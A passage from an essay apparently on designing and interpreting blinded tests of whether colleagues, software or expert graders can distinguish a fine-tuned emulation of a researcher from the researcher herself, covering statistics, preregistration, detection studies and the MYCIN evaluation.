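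The result depends on the starting assumptions, though. The same 13 correct verdicts are about 1.6 times as likely under exact guessing as under an alternative in which any accuracy is equally likely. If the alternative allows only accuracies above 50%, the verdicts are about 1.2 times as likely under the alternative as under guessing. A builder could quote whichever ratio suited them, but both are too close to 1 to settle anything.

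Bayesian methods are most useful here for estimating how much judges and questions differ. With only eight judges, the experimenters can start from a plausible range for the differences between them, such as 0.05 to 0.15, based on earlier studies. This helps avoid an estimate that all eight are equally good. The experimenters should publish the results for several starting assumptions, including one that a sceptic would choose.

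### What to fix before the first verdict

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting the data. It is especially important here because the experimenters can break down the results in many ways. Five kinds of rival answer, three grades of question and four groups of judges give 60 accuracies. If every judge were guessing, about three of the 60 would still be significant at the 5% level. The plan should therefore name one main result, such as close colleagues' accuracy on all emulation pairs, and label the others exploratory.

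For that result, the plan should state:

- the number of judges and questions, with the assumed standard deviations behind them
- the equivalence margin and the reasons for it
- the exact model, and what to do if the software fails to fit it
- the rules for excluding judges, questions and individual verdicts
- when data collection will stop

Stopping rules are necessary because experimenters who check the results as they arrive can stop when the results suit them. If colleagues are only guessing, testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points gives about a 14% chance of at least one significant result. A builder who wants a null result can get one more easily, by stopping while the test is still too small to detect much. Keeping the answer key locked until all the verdicts are in prevents both.

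If the experimenters want to be able to stop early, they can plan one interim analysis at the halfway point. Using a significance threshold of about 2.9% both there and at the end keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Someone who has no contact with the judges should run the interim analysis and tell the others only whether to continue.

The plan should also say what to do if too few colleagues take part. If only seven of the 12 agree, raising the number of questions from 20 to 37 would restore the original standard error under the assumptions in the worked example. The experimenters can safely make that change before judging starts, but not after anyone has seen the first seven judges' results.

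## What would a null result show, and what would it not?

Suppose 16 colleagues each judge 40 pairs and pick the researcher's answer 326 times out of 640. That is 51%, and under the assumptions used to plan the test, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 56%. The whole interval lies within the 10-point equivalence margin the experimenters chose beforehand. The builders can therefore claim that colleagues like these, given this much time and questions like these, pick her answer from a single pair at most 60% of the time on average.

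They will probably want to claim more, for example that nobody can tell the emulation from her or that it can do her job. The test doesn't support those claims, because it didn't cover larger amounts of text, other judges or other kinds of work, and it didn't measure the quality of the answers.

### From one answer to many

A colleague who can't recognise the researcher from one answer may recognise her from 100. If she writes "probably" slightly more often than the emulation does, a colleague couldn't tell from a single paragraph but might notice when comparing many answers from each.

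When a judge adds up his impressions of n answers from each source, the average difference between the totals grows in proportion to n. The random variation grows only in proportion to √n, because high and low impressions partly cancel out. The combined d-prime is therefore

d′ₙ = √n × d′

A judge with a d-prime of 0.2 is right about 56% of the time on one pair of answers. With 25 answers from each source, the judge's d-prime rises to 1 and accuracy to 76%. With 100 from each, d-prime is 2 and accuracy is 92%.

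| Accuracy on one pair | 10 answers from each source | 25 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 74% | 90% |
| 56% (d-prime of 0.2) | 67% | 76% | 92% |
| 60% | 79% | 90% | 99% |

A colleague who compared 25 answers from each source would thus identify an emulation at the edge of the 10-point margin nine times out of ten. Someone who consults the emulation every week will have read 25 of its answers within six months, although he won't have the researcher's answers to the same questions for comparison.

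These figures assume that the cues are consistent and independent. A cue is consistent if it points the same way each time. If the emulation is blunter than she is about statistics but gentler about experiments, the differences cancel out unless the judge works out the pattern. Independence means that each answer supplies fresh evidence, which it wouldn't if she had written all her answers in a week when she was ill and unusually terse. If the random variation in impressions of answers from the same source has a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

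d′ₙ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the accuracy with 100 answers from 92% to 67%, and further answers would hardly help.

The judge also has to combine the evidence, which people may not do unless something makes them suspicious. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes an extreme example, in which Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later identified the imitation partly because he used semicolons for a different grammatical function than she did.

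Experimenters can test larger sets directly by giving each colleague two folders of answers to the same 25 questions and asking which folder is the researcher's. Eight colleagues then give only eight verdicts, however, and all eight must be right for a significant result. If each colleague independently has a 76% chance of being right, that will happen in only 11% of tests. Using four pairs of folders would help, but the researcher would have to answer 100 questions.

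### From these judges to any judge

A null result can mean that the two sets of answers hardly differ, or that they differ but the judges miss the difference. Zhao and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout.

Their short-story experiment suggests that people can miss differences that software detects. A simple statistical model using 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, while human judges averaged no more than about 65%. The experimenters had kept only answers that correctly explained the story, so neither people nor software could identify GPT-5 by its misunderstandings.

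A null result could go out of date even if the emulation never changes, because colleagues may learn what to look for. People paid considerable attention to length, which had distinguished GPT-4 from a human but no longer distinguished GPT-5. When the task was to find the AI's answer, frequent chatbot users made better use of punctuation and typing errors as clues.

Software can also tell AI writing from human writing in very short texts. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models write one-sentence replies to social media posts in the style of existing users. They trained a classifier on labelled replies and tested it on others. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. The researchers then tried adding samples of the user's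 writing, retrieving relevant old posts, fine-tuning the models, and choosing the most human-looking of 20 replies. Accuracy fell to between 70% and 80%, still well above chance. Most of the models were small, but the one large model was not clearly harder to detect.

That classifier only had to tell people from machines. Authorship-verification software has a task closer to a colleague's, since it estimates whether a particular person wrote a text. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of someone's emails, text messages or tweets and asked it to rewrite another person's text in that style. They tried four kinds of prompt and six verification methods. The software generally rejected the imitations, and some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. One reason was GPT-4o's more varied vocabulary.

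Most of the newer models tested in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) had similar difficulties. Six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, imitated 100 people who wrote Amazon reviews in a consistent style. Software measured the distance between texts. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, while reviews by different people were 0.37 apart, and an imitation succeeded if it came within 0.26 of the real author. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied far more sentences and phrases from the sample reviews than people reuse from their own.

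These experiments prompted models rather than fine-tuning one for each author, so they may underestimate how well a carefully built emulation can imitate a particular writer. Gupta and Ishihara also cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more sophisticated attacks made verification software accept up to 78% of imitations. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment on literary style, a commercial detector missed almost all the machine writing once the models were fine-tuned.

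Technical prose may also be harder for some programs to attribute. Abbas (2025), *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, tested whether software could tell which of two 500-word continuations came from the original human author. A program that compared writing style was right about 81% of the time across six kinds of text but only 55% of the time on academic articles. On the same academic passages, GPT-4o was right 73% of the time when it had written the rival continuation itself and 87% when a Llama model had. If one detector fails on the researcher's technical answers, another may still succeed.

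Whether it matters that software can tell the answers apart depends on how people use the emulation. A colleague who wants advice about a monitor loses nothing if software can identify the emulation by its punctuation. But a builder who claims that the emulation's answers are identical to the researcher's has to explain why a program can separate them. The experimenters should try several detectors after the human judging and report how many labelled answers each one needed, because a program trained on 1,000 labelled answers has much more information about the emulation's habits than a colleague who is reading it for the first time.

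### Conversations, projects and rare cases

Suppose the researcher and the emulation both recommend testing the monitor on the 12 real mistakes. In a conversation, her colleague could ask each whether they would still recommend this with only five mistakes, or if 11 of the 12 came from the same bug. He could also raise a bad objection to see whether they conceded. The emulation's first answer might be as convincing as hers, but its answers could become unconvincing by the fourth question.

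In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), judges who questioned a person and GPT-3.5 live through a phone app identified them correctly every time, although judges who only read conversations had done much worse. Technical jargon from physics and chemistry was among the clues that could help separate the two. But some clues had little to do with understanding, because GPT-3.5 refused to discuss politics and the people typed on phones at varying speeds. GPT-4.5 later did well in live five-minute chats run by Jones and Bergen, so live questioning doesn't always expose a machine. Nobody appears to have tested an emulation in an hour-long technical discussion with the researcher's colleagues.

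A long project is harder still to predict from written answers. If the emulation made the same choice as the researcher 95% of the time, independently at each step, it would match her on 20 choices in a row only 36% of the time. In practice the steps wouldn't be independent. If the emulation picked a different dataset in the first week, it would soon face problems she would never have had, and her test answers would be little help in predicting how she would handle them. Some differences would be harmless, since many projects can succeed in more than one way, but the test can't show which differences would matter.

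We can calculate how easily a test misses rare failures. If the emulation makes a serious mistake on one question in 100, a random set of 40 questions has a 67% chance of containing no such mistakes. The test would need about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Even if the mistake did appear in the test, the average could hide it. Suppose all 16 colleagues caught it and guessed on the other 39 questions. Their expected accuracy would be 51.25%, which is still close to chance. One bad answer in 100 may be acceptable to someone who wants help wording an abstract, but a laboratory that asks the emulation to review safety plans might care about that answer more than the other 99. Such a laboratory should write questions about unusual and dangerous situations and have someone examine each answer.

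### Style can improve without substance

If colleagues can't tell the answers apart, the emulation's answers could still be worse than the researcher's, because a forced choice doesn't require anyone to check them. An early warning came in 2023, when many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reporting that the results were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained a series of such models for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare their answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. The workers judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

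But training on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers brought little or no improvement on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and more training sometimes made the scores worse. In one example, a model trained this way explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with the same confident introduction, list and summary as ChatGPT. Its explanation was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

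The finding shows that a model can learn how someone writes much faster than it learns what they know, and that untrained readers may not notice the difference. GPT-4 didn't reliably detect it either, since its ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers'. But the crowd workers were not specialists, and a close colleague of the researcher would catch many errors that they missed. The finding also doesn't show that a current emulation would lack technical knowledge, because the base models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and modern ones have much more knowledge.

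*Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) provides some newer evidence of the same gap in a technical field. It describes a 24-billion-parameter model trained to design molecules and plan how to make them. The model learned correct notation more readily than it learned which molecules are possible or which reactions would work. Training improved all three, but the model still made mistakes about the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms and occasionally invented references.

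Making an emulation harder to detect can make its content less accurate. Pagan and colleagues chose among 20 replies in two ways, picking either the one a classifier rated most human or the one closest in meaning to the real user's reply. The two methods picked the same reply only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. On Bluesky, the median similarity to the real reply was 0.51 when they selected for meaning and 0.32 when they selected for looking human.

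Selecting for meaning requires the real reply, so it wouldn't work on a new question. Two people can also write different but equally sensible replies to a post. Still, builders who select outputs only for fooling a detector should check whether those outputs represent the researcher's views less accurately than the rejected ones.

### Grading the answers without asking who wrote them

In a blinded quality test, as in a detection test, judges don't know the source of each answer, but they rate how good it is instead of guessing who wrote it. An early example is the test of MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to recommend drugs for serious infections. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's choices with those of nine human prescribers in ten difficult cases of meningitis.

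*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited version of their article, describes the method in detail. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student worked from the same case summaries. The experimenters added the treatment each patient had received, put all the prescriptions into one format and shuffled them. Eight specialists from other institutions first wrote their own recommendation for each case. They then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. They didn't know who the prescribers were, or that one was a program.

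| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 0 or 1 of 10 each |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, which doesn't show that the program was better. But it was clearly competitive with the specialists on these cases. The evaluators might have recognised the computer's prescriptions immediately if asked to pick them out, but that wouldn't have made the prescriptions any worse.

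The comparison with the real cause of each infection was important because the specialists often disagreed. In one case, MYCIN and four of the specialists prescribed penicillin alone, but four others wanted to add a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. The specialists' ratings were also needed because they could penalise overtreatment, which a check against the cause would miss. The doctors who treated the patients never missed a treatable cause, but in eight cases they prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those cases one drug or none would have been enough.

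A study of teaching shows why it matters who does the grading. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 conversations in which expert maths teachers had responded to children's mistakes. GPT-4o wrote down the methods the teachers seemed to be using and followed them to write new responses. These scored about 0.7 points higher out of 10 than the teachers' own, and also scored higher than responses GPT-4o wrote with a guide based on interviews with experts.

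GPT-4o also graded the responses, rating each for usefulness, care and how human it sounded. To check the ratings, eight experienced tutors graded a sample of 40 responses without knowing where they came from. The rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.71 overall and 0.79 for care, but only 0.54 for usefulness, the part that most concerns teaching. Responses scored higher for care and sounding human with GPT-4o's own guide than with the interview-based guide, but the gain in usefulness was not significant.

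Grading by other companies' models largely supported the main findings. That makes it less likely that the results came from GPT-4o's bias toward its own work, though different models can share a bias toward encouraging language. The experiment didn't measure whether children learned more from the responses. It is good evidence that a model can extract useful guidance from experts' behaviour, but weaker evidence that this guidance works better in the classroom than the experts' own.

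For an emulation, the graders could be specialists who don't know the researcher. They would write their own answers first, then rate the researcher's, the emulation's and another expert's. If later results can settle a question, the experimenters should wait for them. For example, if the researcher and the emulation give different reasons why monitors trained on real mistakes did worse, someone can run the experiments that each proposed and see which explanation the results support.

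### Is colleagues' judgement good enough?

A defender of the detection test could reply that most research questions have no answer key. Scientists decide which advice to follow by asking whether it makes sense to people who know the subject. If colleagues respond to the emulation's answers as they would to the researcher's, it can already do much of what they want from her. Requiring proof that its answers are correct would hold it to a standard that nobody applies to her.

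A null result from colleagues is much better evidence than one from crowd workers, especially if the colleagues' written reasons discuss the proposed experiments and not only the prose. It is most persuasive in work where people soon find out whether advice was good. A colleague who has followed the researcher's debugging suggestions for six years has seen many of them succeed or fail, and has probably learned to recognise a bad one.

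But in the forced choice, a judge only picks the answer he thinks is the researcher's. He doesn't say whether he would follow either one. He may reject both, or notice a mistake in the emulation's answer and choose it anyway because the researcher often makes that mistake. He also has only a few minutes per pair, while checking a proposal properly might take a week. The defender's argument would be stronger if judges also rated whether they would act on each answer.

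The argument is weakest when the colleagues judging the answers share the emulation's misconceptions. Suppose the emulation gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and colleagues would normally notice 80% of its errors and miss four. If half of the errors are beliefs that the colleagues share, they will miss all ten of those and two of the others, or 12 in total. Shared misconceptions are quite likely in a small field, because the colleagues and the emulation have learned from many of the same papers.

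If the researcher shares the emulation's error, replacing her with it loses nothing. But people often consult a particular researcher because she notices what others have missed. If the emulation replaces her unusual objection with the standard view, colleagues may find the standard view more plausible and even more typical of her, as the Dennett experts did when they preferred a model's answer about robots to his. The emulation would then pass the test even though it had left out her most valuable contribution.

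Feedback is also poor in some of the work where people would most like to use an emulation. A monitor that misses one dangerous action in 10,000 may seem to work for years, so colleagues who approved a bad design might never find out. On questions like these, their agreement is a reason to examine an answer further, but not enough to rely on it. For low-risk advice with quick results, a laboratory could reasonably start using the emulation after a null result if colleagues know they are consulting an emulation and the laboratory tracks how the advice turns out.

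The table assumes a null result from a test large enough to show equivalence within the chosen margin.

| Claim | Does the null result support it? | Further test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues like these can't tell single answers apart by more than the margin | Yes, on average and for similar questions | A repeat when the emulation changes or colleagues get used to it |
| Colleagues couldn't tell 25 or 100 answers apart | No | Folders of answers from each source |
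| No person or program could tell the answers apart | No | Skilled human detectors and several kinds of software |
| The emulation would pass in a technical conversation | No | Live questioning by colleagues, with typing speed hidden |
| It could take her place on a long project | No | The same project given to both, with experts reviewing the decisions and results |
| It doesn't make rare, serious mistakes | No | Hundreds of questions, including many about unusual and dangerous cases |
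| It states her views | Partly, where judges know her views | The researcher marks which answers she agrees with |
| Its answers are correct | Very little | Blinded grading by outside experts, and comparison with real outcomes |
| It gives colleagues useful advice | Somewhat, if they judged the content and could recognise bad advice | Random assignment of real requests to her or the emulation, with later results compared |
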